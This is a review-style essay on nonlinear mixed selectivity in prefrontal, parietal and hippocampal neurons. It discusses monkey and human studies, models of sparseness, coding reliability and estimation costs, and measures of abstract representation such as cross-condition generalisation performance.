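Dang, Jaffe and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, asked whether nonlinear mixing appears when animals learn a task that seems to call for it. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex of six monkeys with no experience of cognitive tasks. At first, the monkeys only had to look at the centre of a screen while two stimuli appeared in turn. They then trained four of the monkeys to report whether the second stimulus matched the first, in location in one task and in shape in another. They recorded more than a thousand neurons for each combination of task and training stage.

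Dang and colleagues classified a neuron as nonlinear mixed if its response showed a significant interaction between the stimulus and whether that stimulus matched the earlier one. They also took random samples of 200 neurons and measured the dimensionality of each as the number of components that best reconstructed held-out trials.

| Measure | Location, before training | Location, after | Shape, before training | Shape, after |
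|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear mixed neurons, during second stimulus | 6.2% | 12.3% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Nonlinear mixed neurons, in the delay after it | 2.8% | 6.2% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Dimensionality, during second stimulus | 5.72 | 10.33 | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Dimensionality, in the delay after it | 3.25 | 6.29 | 2.43 | 2.11 |

Training roughly doubled the share of nonlinear mixed neurons in the location task, to 12.3%, and hardly changed it in the shape task. The test for an interaction used a 5% threshold, so about one neuron in twenty would pass it even if none had a real interaction. The shares in the shape task are close to that rate, and only the 12.3% is far above it. The increase in the location task was concentrated in the mid-dorsal prefrontal cortex, where the share rose from 8.2% to 21.8%.

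The monkeys were passive before training and active after it, so the increase might have come from doing the task rather than learning it. To check this, Dang and colleagues showed the trained monkeys the passive version again. The share of nonlinear mixed neurons was 9.3% in the passive version and 11.7% in the active one, which was not a significant difference. Learning therefore seems the more likely cause.

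Mixing was about as common in a third, harder task, in which the monkeys had to remember location and shape together. Such a task should favour neurons that respond to conjunctions. Dang and colleagues compared the same neurons' responses to the same shapes in this task and in the shape task. During the second stimulus, 4.4% of neurons showed nonlinear mixed selectivity in the harder task and 4.1% in the easier one. In the following delay, the figures were 5.9% and 4.6%. Neither difference was significant. All these shares are near the chance rate, though, so the comparison mostly confirms that mixing involving shape was scarce in both tasks.

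Equal-sized groups of linear and nonlinear neurons also carried similar amounts of decodable information, except in one period of the shape task, when the linear neurons carried more. This is a weak test of the theory because the researchers decoded only the stimulus and its match status, and the theory predicts an advantage for nonlinear neurons when a readout depends on many different combinations of variables.

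Dang and colleagues also found no difference in interaction strength between correct and error trials, whereas Rigotti and colleagues had reported one. They warned that they had little power to detect a change because error trials were few and unevenly distributed. When they reduced the number of correct trials to match, they saw little nonlinear mixing on those trials either, so a drop on error trials would have been hard to detect.

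### Prefrontal against parietal neurons

The same laboratory then directly compared the prefrontal cortex with the posterior parietal cortex, which lies towards the back of the brain and is active in many of the same memory tasks. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, recorded 404 prefrontal and 654 parietal neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys saw a square, waited three seconds and saw a second square. They kept their eyes still if the second square was in the same place as the first, and looked at it if it was not. The researchers looked for neurons whose preference for locations depended on whether the square came first or second.

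The researchers found such an interaction in 35 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 parietal neurons (4.4%). Prefrontal neurons were more selective, which might have inflated the difference, but the difference remained significant when they compared samples matched for selectivity. With a 5% threshold, chance would yield about 20 prefrontal and 33 parietal neurons. So there's evidence of a modest amount of this kind of mixing in the prefrontal sample, but no evidence of it in the parietal sample.

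The mixing was also simple. Of the 35 prefrontal neurons, 17 distinguished locations only for the second square. Such a neuron shows an interaction between location and order, but it could easily be specialized for comparing the new square with the remembered one. Across the population, responses to the first and second squares lay on planes only about 17 degrees apart in prefrontal cortex and 11 degrees apart in parietal cortex.

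One result does connect nonlinear mixing with learning. In each session the mismatching squares all appeared at a single reference location, which changed from day to day. The monkeys' overall performance improved during a session as they learned that location. Over the same period the average strength of the interaction, measured as an F ratio, rose from 0.99 to 1.15 in prefrontal neurons and from 0.96 to 1.02 in parietal neurons. An F ratio compares the size of an effect with the noise and averages about 1 when there is no effect, so the prefrontal neurons went from no detectable interaction to a small one.

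Again, the researchers found no difference between correct and error trials. The average F ratio in prefrontal cortex was 0.95 for correct trials and 0.96 for errors. Both are close to the value expected from noise, so there was no measurable interaction on correct trials that could have disappeared on error trials. Dang and colleagues raise the same concern. These null results show that monkeys can do such tasks with little nonlinear mixing of the tested kind in the recorded neurons, but the drop in dimensionality reported in 2013 could still be real.

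### Why the studies might disagree

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between testing neurons one at a time and testing a population. Suppose an interaction shifts each neuron's firing rate by a fifth of its trial-to-trial noise. With a handful of trials per condition, a test on single neurons will usually miss the shift. If a readout adds up 400 such neurons, the signal grows 400-fold while independent noise grows only 20-fold, so the summed shift is four times as large as the noise. Many weak interactions can therefore make a population high-dimensional even when few neurons pass a significance test.

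This argument depends on the noise being independent between neurons, which is always true when they are combined from different sessions. In a living brain, shared noise may prevent a readout from gaining much by adding weakly nonlinear cells. A population estimate like the one from 2013 could then overstate how much the brain can extract. Counting only significant neurons could still underestimate the amount of mixing.

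The method cannot be the whole explanation, because Dang and colleagues also measured dimensionality across the population and found the same pattern as in single neurons, with a large increase for location and none for shape. The tasks differed too. The monkeys in the 2013 analysis switched between two kinds of memory test and had to remember two objects in order, which calls for more combinations than matching a pair of stimuli. The increase was also much larger in the mid-dorsal region than in the whole sample, so two laboratories could get different results by placing their electrodes a few millimetres apart.

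### A test in the human brain

All of these experiments required electrodes in the brain. In *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, Taylor and Xu (2024) instead used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, to look for nonlinear mixing in 13 people. Each measurement covered a cube of brain 1.5 millimetres wide, containing a great many neurons. If neighbouring neurons mixed variables in unrelated ways, their nonlinear effects would largely cancel out, so the method can detect only mixing that clusters in space.

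Participants viewed blocks of images from eight categories, such as faces, cats and cars. In one task they pressed a button when an image did not belong to the block's category, and in the other they pressed it when the same image appeared twice in a row. Taylor and Xu discarded the blocks that contained a target, so the remaining blocks were visually equivalent in the two tasks.

To look for interactions between category and task, Taylor and Xu took the difference between the activity patterns for two categories, say cats and cars, separately in each task. If category and task had purely additive effects, the task's contribution would cancel out and the difference would be the same in both tasks. If a classifier can identify the task from the difference, the two interact. Taylor and Xu also compared differences between tasks across categories, and averaged the results of the two tests.

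The classifier succeeded in part of the ventral visual cortex, which helps to identify objects, and in several parietal regions. The evidence was strongest in the superior intraparietal sulcus, a parietal region involved in short-term visual memory. The odds of a real effect there were about 7 to 1, and 8 of the 13 participants showed it individually. In the primary visual cortex, the odds were about even and no participant showed it. But when Taylor and Xu compared early visual, ventral and parietal regions, the strength of the effect did not differ significantly. They also rescaled every activity pattern to have the same spread before comparing patterns. This step is nonlinear, so it might turn an additive response into a small interaction.

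Taylor and Xu's study suggests that the near absence of mixing in the monkeys' parietal neurons was specific to the variables tested. Those neurons might still combine an object's category with the task, even if they do not combine a square's location with its place in the sequence. The study can't confirm or contradict the prefrontal recordings, because Taylor and Xu did not analyse the prefrontal cortex.

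### Learning can remove dimensions

Training added dimensions in the experiments on location, but Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the prefrontal cortex*, found that it removed them as two monkeys learned an XOR rule. On each trial, the monkeys saw a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (a square or a diamond). Only blue with a square and green with a diamond led to a reward. The monkeys only had to keep looking at the screen, but as they learned the rule, they increasingly looked away early when no reward was coming.

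The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons, starting with the monkeys' first session on the task. They compared the neurons with two models. In the random model, each neuron responds to colour, shape and their XOR with random strengths, so a linear readout can extract all three. In the minimal model, neurons respond strongly only to the XOR. Early in learning, the recorded neurons resembled the random model. Later they became more like the minimal one, and the population became lower-dimensional. When the researchers introduced new stimuli that followed the same rule, the population came to represent them along the same axis as the old ones.

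The population lost diversity, but not nonlinear mixing. A neuron that responds only to the XOR of colour and shape is as nonlinear as a neuron can be, because its response has only an interaction term. The neurons of the minimal model all share one pattern, so they span a single dimension instead of three. An experimenter who called that pattern "expected reward" would describe the trained neurons as purely selective.

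Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex starts with a varied code that would support many rules and then simplifies it once the animal knows which rule applies. This might account for the high dimensionality found in 2013, since those monkeys kept switching between tests. It fits less easily with the increase after training in the location task, but those monkeys had no reason to compare the two stimuli before training, whereas Wójcik and colleagues compared stages of learning within a task whose rewards always depended on the XOR.

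### One population for several jobs

*Building Compositional Tasks with Shared Neural Subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prefrontal cortex uses some of the same patterns of activity for different tasks. Monkeys performed three related tasks that involved sorting objects by shape or colour, and their prefrontal cortex reused some subspaces (sets of directions within activity space) across the tasks. This reuse requires some consistency, because a pattern for "red" is of little use in a second task if that task changes it beyond recognition.

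In *Compositional architecture* (2025), monkeys remembered locations in two tasks that required different responses. The same prefrontal population represented the remembered location in a subspace shared by both tasks, and the task itself in a separate, orthogonal subspace. This is the geometry of an additive code, in which changing the task shifts the points for all the locations together. In the 2013 estimate, by contrast, task type interacted with the objects in every possible way.

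The two findings may still be compatible. As Taylor and Xu point out, a readout trained in one context can work in another even when some neurons mix nonlinearly, as long as others respond consistently. A population could code location stably in some dimensions and have nonlinear interactions in the rest. We cannot tell how large the rest is just by finding the stable part.

The content of a subspace can also change over time. Wentz, Brincat and colleagues, in *Recycling of prefrontal subspaces dynamically multiplexes information*, report from two sets of recordings that a prefrontal subspace need not be reserved for one type of information at one stage of a trial. Osako, Sur, Buschman and colleagues found similar evidence in mice, in a *Nature Neuroscience* study described in MIT's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* (August 2026). The mice heard two tones and had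 to respond according to whether the tones matched. A group of prefrontal neurons held the first tone in memory until the second one came, and then held the planned action until the mouse responded. Neurons in the parietal cortex appeared to store only the tone.

Osako and colleagues describe these prefrontal cells as having a single function, keeping something in memory, with different contents at different times. Someone who recorded one of the cells might instead conclude that it responds to two unrelated things, a sound and a movement. The cells also meet the definition of nonlinear mixed selectivity if the stage of the trial counts as a task variable, because their response to the tone depends on the stage. But this doesn't require the diverse mixtures that Rigotti and colleagues described, since a cell can store one item and then another without ever combining them.

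The researchers next plan to inhibit these groups of neurons at different stages of the task and observe how the mice behave. This would test causally whether the mice need the neurons for both kinds of memory. It would not settle the question left over from the 2013 error trials, because inhibiting a neuron removes both its separate responses and its interactions.

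## What mixing costs

Nonlinear mixing makes conditions easier to tell apart by increasing the distance between their activity patterns. It also increases the distance between patterns from trials that differ only by noise, which a readout should treat alike. Mixing can cause further problems when a readout has to recover one variable from neurons that respond to several.

### Similar inputs and noisy repeats

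Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) modelled this conflict in *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization–discrimination trade-off*. Discrimination means responding differently to similar inputs, and generalisation means responding consistently to noisy versions of the same input. In the model, two groups of input neurons carry different information, such as an object and its context. A second layer of neurons receives random connections from both groups, and each neuron fires if its weighted input exceeds a threshold. The random connections mix the two sources without training, and the threshold makes the mixing nonlinear. A linear readout then learns to classify combinations of object and context from the second layer's activity.

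The threshold controls the neurons' sparseness, the share of inputs each one responds to. A neuron with a high threshold fires only when its total input is unusually large, so a small change in the input can silence it.

A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose each input line is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the random weights follow a bell curve, and the second layer is very large. Suppose also that changing only the context changes a quarter of the input lines on average, and that noise flips 5% of the lines between two presentations of the same combination. The first two rows of the table give the share of neurons that change their response, divided by the share that would change between two unrelated inputs. The last row gives the strength of the interaction between object and context, which a readout needs for functions like XOR. This strength is 1 when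 all four combinations of two objects and two contexts evoke unrelated patterns.

| | Input lines | Neurons respond to 50% of inputs | To 10% | To 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same object, different context | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Noisy repeat | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Interaction strength | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Object and context occupy separate input lines, so they don't interact there. Every version of the second layer adds an interaction, and sparser neurons add more. But the second layer also spreads out the noisy repeats, by a larger factor than it spreads out the similar inputs. Very sparse neurons also give the readout little to average over in a layer of realistic size. If each neuron responds to 1% of inputs, a layer of a thousand has only about ten active at a time. Barak and colleagues found that the best sparseness depends on the task, but was close to 10%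 in all the realistic situations they analysed.

Fruit flies face the same problem when they learn smells. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* describes the limits of a code in which each smell activates only one of the roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent smells in the fly's mushroom body. The fly could encode no more smells than it has Kenyon cells, and would miss a smell whenever its cell failed to fire. Some overlap between the patterns of active cells also helps the fly recognise a smell it has met before and treat similar mixtures alike.

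The random and minimal models of prefrontal neurons in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* lie at opposite ends of this trade-off. Random mixing gives high discriminability but low generalisability, and minimal selectivity gives the reverse. The monkeys' neurons approached minimal selectivity as the animals learned the XOR rule.

### When the mixed neurons are noisy themselves

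In the calculation above, noise enters with the inputs, and the mixing amplifies it. When noise arises in the mixed neurons themselves, mixing can instead reduce errors, because it moves patterns further apart and makes them harder to confuse. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) analysed this case in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*.

The stimuli have K variables with n possible values each. The order of mixing, O, is the number of variables that each neuron combines. Each neuron fires for one combination of values of O variables, regardless of the other variables' values, and the population has one neuron for every such combination. If the variables are colour and shape, a red square activates two neurons in the order-1 code, one for red and one for square. In the order-2 code, it activates only the neuron for red squares.

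Changing the square from red to blue silences one neuron and activates another in both codes, so at equal firing rates the patterns move the same distance. But the order-1 code has two active neurons and the order-2 code has one. Johnston and colleagues gave the codes equal energy, defined as the sum of the squared firing rates, so the single conjunctive neuron can fire more strongly. This doubles the squared distance between the two patterns. In general, for K features and mixing of order O, the squared distance between the closest patterns is 2O/K times the energy, so it grows with the order of mixing.

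The researchers added independent Gaussian noise to each neuron and used a maximum-likelihood decoder, which picks the stimulus most likely to have produced the noisy response. They counted an error whenever it picked the wrong stimulus. The error rate is approximately

N × Q(S × √(O/(2K)))

where S is the signal-to-noise ratio (the square root of the energy divided by the noise variance), N is the number of stimuli closest to the correct one, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. N is K(n − 1) for orders below K, and nᴷ − 1 when O equals K. The table applies this formula to three variables with five values each and a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.

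| Order of mixing | Neurons required | Active neurons per stimulus | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 15 | 3 | 1 in 700 |
| 2 | 75 | 3 | 1 in 820,000 |
| 3 (full) | 125 | 1 | 1 in 82 million |

In every case Johnston and colleagues examined at this signal-to-noise ratio, pure codes made several orders of magnitude more errors than the best mixed code.

The mixed codes in the table use more neurons, but this does not explain their advantage. Replacing one neuron that fires ten spikes with two that fire about seven each keeps both the energy and the distances the same. A pure code could therefore spread its activity over 125 neurons without becoming more reliable. But neurons use energy even when they are silent. With one unit of energy added for maintaining each neuron, pure codes did better when total energy was low. For three five-valued variables, mixed codes did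 better above a total of 135 units. For many sets of stimuli, a mixed code would need no more neurons than a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains.

The advantage also depends on how one measures error. A fully mixed code puts every pattern at the same distance from every other, so a decoding mistake is as likely to confuse an orientation of 90 degrees with 180 as with 100. Johnston and colleagues found that pure and less mixed codes had a lower mean squared error than the fully mixed code when energy was scarce, but as energy increased, the fully mixed code came to have a lower error than the pure one. Broader responses, where each neuron fires for a range of neighbouring values, made the errors smaller but more frequent.

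A fully mixed neuron in the table responds to one stimulus in 125, which is much sparser than the 10% Barak and colleagues recommend. Johnston and colleagues give two reasons why some earlier models favoured less mixing. Those models had a fixed number of neurons that responded to random subsets of the inputs, whereas theirs adds neurons until every combination has one. The neurons in the earlier models also responded when a weighted sum of inputs exceeded a threshold, rather than to exact conjunctions. Johnston and colleagues also tested noise in the inputs. When they randomly flipped the activity of neurons in a pure input code, some of the more mixed codes made more errors than the less mixed ones, but noise that only shifted a variable to a neighbouring value affected all orders equally.

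If mixing makes a code more reliable, the brain might mix variables that no task requires it to combine. Johnston and colleagues tested this using recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, part of the parietal cortex, in monkeys categorising the motion of dots. On some trials the monkeys also made an eye movement unrelated to the category. Of 61 neurons, 40 responded to at least one of the two variables separately, and 31 responded to at least one combination of them. The theory predicts this, but nonlinear neurons that receive both signals would probably mix them whether or not mixing improved reliability.

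Research on bats, which Johnston and colleagues also discuss, gives more specific support. Some neurons that track a bat's head direction respond to either its horizontal angle or its pitch, and others to combinations of the two. More of them combine the angles when the bat is manoeuvring quickly and there is little time to average out noise. During long, steady flights, more of them respond to a single angle, which allows the code to represent direction more finely.

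### Influences that nobody controlled

Another drawback, according to Rigotti and colleagues, is that strongly nonlinear neurons are sensitive to uncontrolled influences. One such influence is the animal's motivation, with strength m. If a neuron's rate is a + m, a change in motivation shifts its response to every condition equally, and the effect of a stays the same. If its rate is a × b × m, the same change alters the differences between conditions, which the readout relies on. The experimenter sees this as extra noise in the neuron's response to a and b, although the neuron may be responding reliably to an unmeasured third variable.

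A simulation supports the idea that mixed responses are fragile. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a recurrent network whose neurons responded to single task variables and to combinations of them. As the researchers added noise to the network's input, fewer neurons showed significant selectivity of any kind. Selectivity for the most complex combinations declined fastest, and the network's performance dropped too. Part of the difference could be statistical, because noise hides small effects first and interactions are often smaller than the effects of single variables. That can't explain the drop in performance, but the noise could have harmed performance in other ways too.

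### Estimating each of several stimuli

Neurons in many visual areas respond to two objects with roughly the average of their responses to each object alone. Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, asked how much this averaging harms a readout that has to estimate both stimuli. In their main model, the stimuli are two values on a circle, such as two directions of motion, and the average response of a neuron is

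w × f(s₁) + (1 − w) × f(s₂)

where f(s) is its response to stimulus s alone. One group of neurons gives the weight w to the first stimulus, and a second group gives it to the second. The weight ranges from 1, which means no mixing, to 0.5, which means equal mixing. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. Each neuron has a preferred value of the stimulus, the variance of its noise equals its average response, and the noise is correlated between neurons.

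Orhan and Ma calculated the variance of the best unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) of each stimulus. More mixing always increased this variance. Going from no mixing to equal mixing increased it more than halving the neurons' gain (the strength of all their responses) or doubling their variability relative to their average response. When the two stimuli were similar, mixing could reduce accuracy by several orders of magnitude. Mixing also made the best linear estimator, which is biased, less accurate.

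Their simplified model with two neurons shows where the loss comes from. The neurons fire at rates ws₁ + (1 − w)s₂ and (1 − w)s₁ + ws₂, plus independent noise. Their sum gives s₁ + s₂, however strong the mixing. Their difference is only (2w − 1)(s₁ − s₂), so the readout has to magnify it to recover the difference between the stimuli, and this magnifies the noise too. Compared with no mixing, the variance of each estimate grows by a factor of

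½ × [1 + 1/(2w − 1)²]

This is 1.9 when w is 0.8 and 13 when w is 0.6. When w is 0.5, both neurons carry the same sum and no readout can separate the stimuli. The full population does better because its neurons have different preferred values, but it has the same difficulty when the stimuli are close together.

Mixing also did more harm as the number of stimuli grew. Orhan and Ma simulated up to six stimuli, keeping the number of neurons per group constant. By their fitted trends, doubling the number of stimuli multiplies the variance by about 1.8 if the groups use rearrangements of the same weights, and by about 4.6 if each group has its own random weights. They suggest that this could be part of why people perform worse when they have to deal with more objects at once. The results could also help explain why attention seems to work mainly by selecting one stimulus, which reduces the mixing,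 rather than by strengthening responses or reducing noise.

However, mixing does not have to be harmful. The 45-degree rotation described earlier loses nothing, because one neuron adds the two features and the other subtracts them. Averaging involves no subtraction, so the neurons' responses become more alike as mixing increases. Orhan and Ma showed that two neurons with independent noise of equal size are most informative when the directions in which their responses change fastest are at right angles in the space of the two stimuli, whether or not those directions line up with the individual stimuli. If the neurons' noise is correlated, the best angle is no longer a right angle, and some mixing becomes necessary. In the full model, letting the weights vary between neurons also recovered part of the lost accuracy.

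### How both results can hold

Johnston and colleagues found that mixing could reduce errors by orders of magnitude, but Orhan and Ma found that it could reduce accuracy by orders of magnitude. The table compares their main analyses.

| | Johnston and colleagues | Orhan and Ma |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Identify one of a fixed set of combinations | Estimate two continuous stimuli |
| Form of mixing | One neuron for each conjunction | Average of the responses to each stimulus, with nonnegative weights |
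| Noise | Independent, equal in all neurons | Correlated, larger when a neuron fires more |
| Held constant | Sum of squared firing rates | Number of neurons and total response |
| Readout | Maximum-likelihood choice | Best unbiased estimator; best linear estimator |
| Measure of error | Share of wrong identifications | Variance of each estimate; mean squared error for the linear estimator |

The form of mixing probably matters most, because neither the task nor the noise can explain the whole disagreement between Johnston and colleagues and Orhan and Ma. Johnston and colleagues also found benefits with continuous stimuli, with noise that grew with the firing rate, and even when the decoder had to recover only one variable. For two binary variables and a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, their formula gives an error rate of 2.3% for the pure code and 0.5% for the mixed one. Orhan and Ma found that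 averaging was harmful even when the noise was the same size in every neuron.

Averaging is also a form of linear mixed selectivity, because the effects of the two stimuli add. If two neurons average two binary variables with w = 0.75, the patterns for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are only half as far apart as they would be without mixing. With four conjunctive neurons, the patterns for every pair of conditions are equally far apart. Orhan and Ma's result thus mainly concerns neurons that mix their inputs in similar ways, and has little bearing on conjunctive neurons.

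They also tested two nonlinear rules. One, based on recordings from a visual area that responds to motion, ranges from averaging two responses to taking the larger one. The estimates became more accurate as the rule moved away from averaging. The second rule divides one group's responses by the activity of the other group, and it reduced accuracy much less than averaging did. Nonlinear mixing can therefore still make individual stimuli harder to estimate, but how much harder depends on the rule.

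A similar problem arises in superposition, where overlapping feature directions cause interference. Shi and colleagues observe that theoretical limits in work on superposition often seem to conflict because they assume different decoders, feature distributions or permitted errors.

### Which costs depend on the readout's job

Sparse conjunctive neurons work well for a readout that classifies arbitrary combinations, as long as there are enough of them and their inputs are not too noisy. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* modelled the cerebellum, where a very large layer of neurons mixes incoming signals. When the readout learned random categories, it did best with fewer than 10% of those neurons active. This held for different numbers of associations, amounts of input noise and input dimensions.

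The result changed when the readout had to produce a continuous output, such as a movement command that varies with limb position. If the output changed slowly with the input, the readout did best with many more active neurons. The difference was largest with few training examples. More overlap between the patterns lets the readout apply what it has learned about one input to similar inputs. This helps when those inputs require similar outputs but hurts when they belong to unrelated categories.

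When a readout estimates one variable while others change, how much mixing hurts depends on whether the neurons mix in complementary ways. The variable is hard to recover if the neurons all take similar averages of their inputs, but they can preserve it completely if they add and subtract those inputs in different proportions, even if no neuron responds to only one variable.

Extending a rule to new cases is hardest with full mixing. Suppose a readout is trained to tell red from blue using only squares. In a pure code, the red and blue neurons respond to circles as they do to squares, so the readout works on circles without further training. In a fully mixed code, red and blue circles activate neurons that were silent throughout training, so the readout performs at chance. Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) measures how well a readout works on conditions left out of its training.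 It is a stricter test than the one Barak and colleagues used, which required only a consistent response to noisy versions of familiar inputs.

Johnston and colleagues accept that fully mixed codes may be hard to learn and generalise from, and suggest intermediate mixing as a compromise. If the shapes also vary in size, an order-2 code represents a large red circle with three neurons, one each for "large and red", "red and circular" and "large and circular". The last two never fire while a readout is trained on large and small squares, but the readout can still use the first to classify the circle as red.

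## Abstract variables carried by mixed neurons

Neuroscientists call a variable abstract if a readout of it generalises to new conditions. A readout of colour does this in a pure code but not in a fully mixed one. Variables can still be abstract when every neuron in a population mixes them, because abstraction depends on how the population's activity patterns are arranged.

### Four conditions in three arrangements

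Suppose an animal works in one of two contexts, each with its own rules, and only some trials lead to a reward. Let x be 1 in context 1 and −1 in context 2, and let y be 1 on rewarded trials and −1 on unrewarded ones. Suppose the population's activity in the four conditions lies at the points

(x, y, hxy)

The third coordinate represents the interaction, and h sets its strength. When h is 0, the points form a square. As h increases, two opposite corners rise and the other two fall, until the points form a regular tetrahedron at h = 1. Bernardi and colleagues use similar arrangements to explain abstraction.

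To measure the CCGP of context, researchers train a linear readout to tell the contexts apart using only the rewarded conditions, test it on the unrewarded ones, then swap the two sets and average the results. Ordinary decoding tests the readout on new trials from the same conditions it was trained on.

Going from context 2 to context 1 moves the activity by (2, 0, 2h) on rewarded trials and by (2, 0, −2h) on unrewarded trials. Training a readout on rewarded trials aligns its weights with the first displacement. If h is 0, the two displacements are identical, so the readout works just as well on unrewarded trials. If h is 1, they are at right angles, and both unrewarded points fall on the readout's decision boundary.

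The parallelism score is the cosine of the angle between the two displacements, which here is (1 − h²)/(1 + h²). Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give the general form

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

where ν is the variance due to the interaction divided by the variance due to the variable itself. They assume that the separate effects and the interaction move the activity in directions at right angles to one another. They also show that, for roughly Gaussian noise, the readout's accuracy on the new conditions is about Φ(αd/2σ). Here d is the distance between the two test points, σ is the noise along the readout's direction, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

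The table applies these formulas with noise of 0.4 in every direction. The scores for reward are the same as those for context.

| | Square (h = 0) | Lifted square (h = 0.5) | Tetrahedron (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelism score for context | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| CCGP for context | 99% | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy for XOR, along the third coordinate | 50% | 89% | 99% |
| Average accuracy over the three balanced groupings | 83% | 96% | 99% |

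On the square, context and reward generalise as well as the noise allows, but a readout cannot decode XOR. On the tetrahedron, a readout can separate every grouping, but none of the groupings generalise. On the lifted square, generalisation is four percentage points lower than on the square, and a readout can decode XOR most of the time.

These results don't depend on what the individual neurons do. For example, three neurons could fire at the following rates, plus a constant to keep them positive:

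r₁ = (2x + 2y + hxy)/3

r₂ = (−2x + y + 2hxy)/3

r₃ = (x − 2y + 2hxy)/3

This is a rotation of the original points, so every number in the table stays the same. When h is 0.5, all three neurons have nonlinear mixed selectivity, but a readout trained on rewarded trials still identifies the context on 95% of unrewarded trials.

The weighted sum (2r₁ − 2r₂ + r₃)/3 equals x in all four conditions, whatever the value of h. Even the tetrahedron therefore has a direction that carries only context, which can be found by training a readout on all four conditions. But in the tetrahedron, changing the context shifts the activity differently on rewarded and unrewarded trials, so training a readout on only one kind of trial cannot determine the right weights.

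A high parallelism score does not guarantee a high CCGP. Suppose the points lie at (x + 0.6y, y), where x is 1 in context 1 and −1 in context 2, and y is 1 on rewarded trials and −1 on unrewarded trials. Reward then also shifts activity along the context direction. The displacement between contexts is the same with or without reward, so the parallelism score is 1. On rewarded trials, the contexts lie at 1.6 and −0.4 along that direction, and a readout trained on those trials has its threshold halfway between them, at 0.6. On unrewarded trials, the contexts lie at 0.4 and −1.6, both below the threshold, so the readout assigns all of these trials to context 2. Bernardi and colleagues warn about such slanted arrangements and about noise that is larger in some directions than in others.

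### Monkeys switching between hidden contexts

Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys to respond to four images by releasing a button or continuing to hold it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the context switched without warning, which reversed the correct action for all four images and the reward for two of them. The monkeys usually responded incorrectly to the first image after a switch. They then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, so they had inferred that the other rules had changed as well.

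Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, one for each combination of context, value (reward or no reward) and correct action. The researchers recorded 629 neurons in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex, which they also count as prefrontal. For each of the 35 ways to split the conditions into two groups of four, they trained a readout on three conditions from each group and tested it on the remaining two. They averaged its accuracy over all such choices to get the cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). They called a variable abstract if its CCGP was significantly higher than it would be if the conditions were at random locations in the space of neural activity. For the parallelism score, they tried all 24 ways of pairing conditions across the two groups and kept the highest average cosine between the vectors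 joining the pairs.

The table summarises two 0.9-second periods. The first ended just after an image appeared, before the neurons could respond to it, so value and action in that period refer to the previous trial. The second started when the neurons began responding to the image, and value and action refer to the current trial.

| | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal | Anterior cingulate |
|---|---|---|---|
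| Context, before the response | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Value, before | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Action, before | Decodable, not abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Context, after the image | Abstract | Decodable, not abstract | Very weakly abstract |
| Value and action, after | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Shattering dimensionality, before | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Shattering dimensionality, after | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

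A readout could decode nearly all 35 groupings, although very few were abstract. The researchers tested whether a purely additive code could explain this by simulating populations whose eight conditions lay at the corners of a box, with side lengths adjusted to reproduce the measured CCGP. None of the 100 simulations for each area reached the shattering dimensionality of the real neurons. The recordings are therefore closer to the lifted square, which includes nonlinear mixing, than to the flat, purely additive one.

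Neurons that responded to only one variable were rare, and the abstract variables did not depend particularly on them. A population can also make context abstract by clustering, giving all the conditions in a context nearly the same activity pattern, but then little else can be decoded from the population's activity. Testing for clustering alone would have shown context to be abstract only in the hippocampus. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, emphasise that the abstract code in these recordings kept information about the other variables.

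Once the image appeared, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex no longer represented context in an abstract format, though an ordinary decoder could still identify the context about 90% of the time. At that point the monkey had to combine the context with the image to choose an action. The correct action for every image reversed with the context, so the choice had the form of an XOR problem, which requires nonlinear mixing of image and context. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that this mixing may explain the loss of abstraction, but the monkey decided too quickly for them to measure the geometry of the representation during the decision.

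In a commentary on the preprint, Walters (2020) asked how one can distinguish context from time, given that all the trials of one context occur close together. The contexts alternated many times in a session, so a steady drift in activity would not match these changes. But trials in a context shared only a tendency to follow one another, so any signal for context had to depend on recent events.

When the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for context before the image appeared was 11 percentage points lower in the hippocampus and about 7 points lower in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding of context did not fall significantly, which Bernardi and colleagues present as a sign that the geometry mattered for behaviour. I find this comparison weak because the estimated falls in ordinary decoding were about three times as uncertain as those in CCGP. They were 7 points in the hippocampus and 6 and 5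 in the prefrontal areas, where they were almost as large as the falls in CCGP. The monkeys may just have had a poorer signal for context on those trials.

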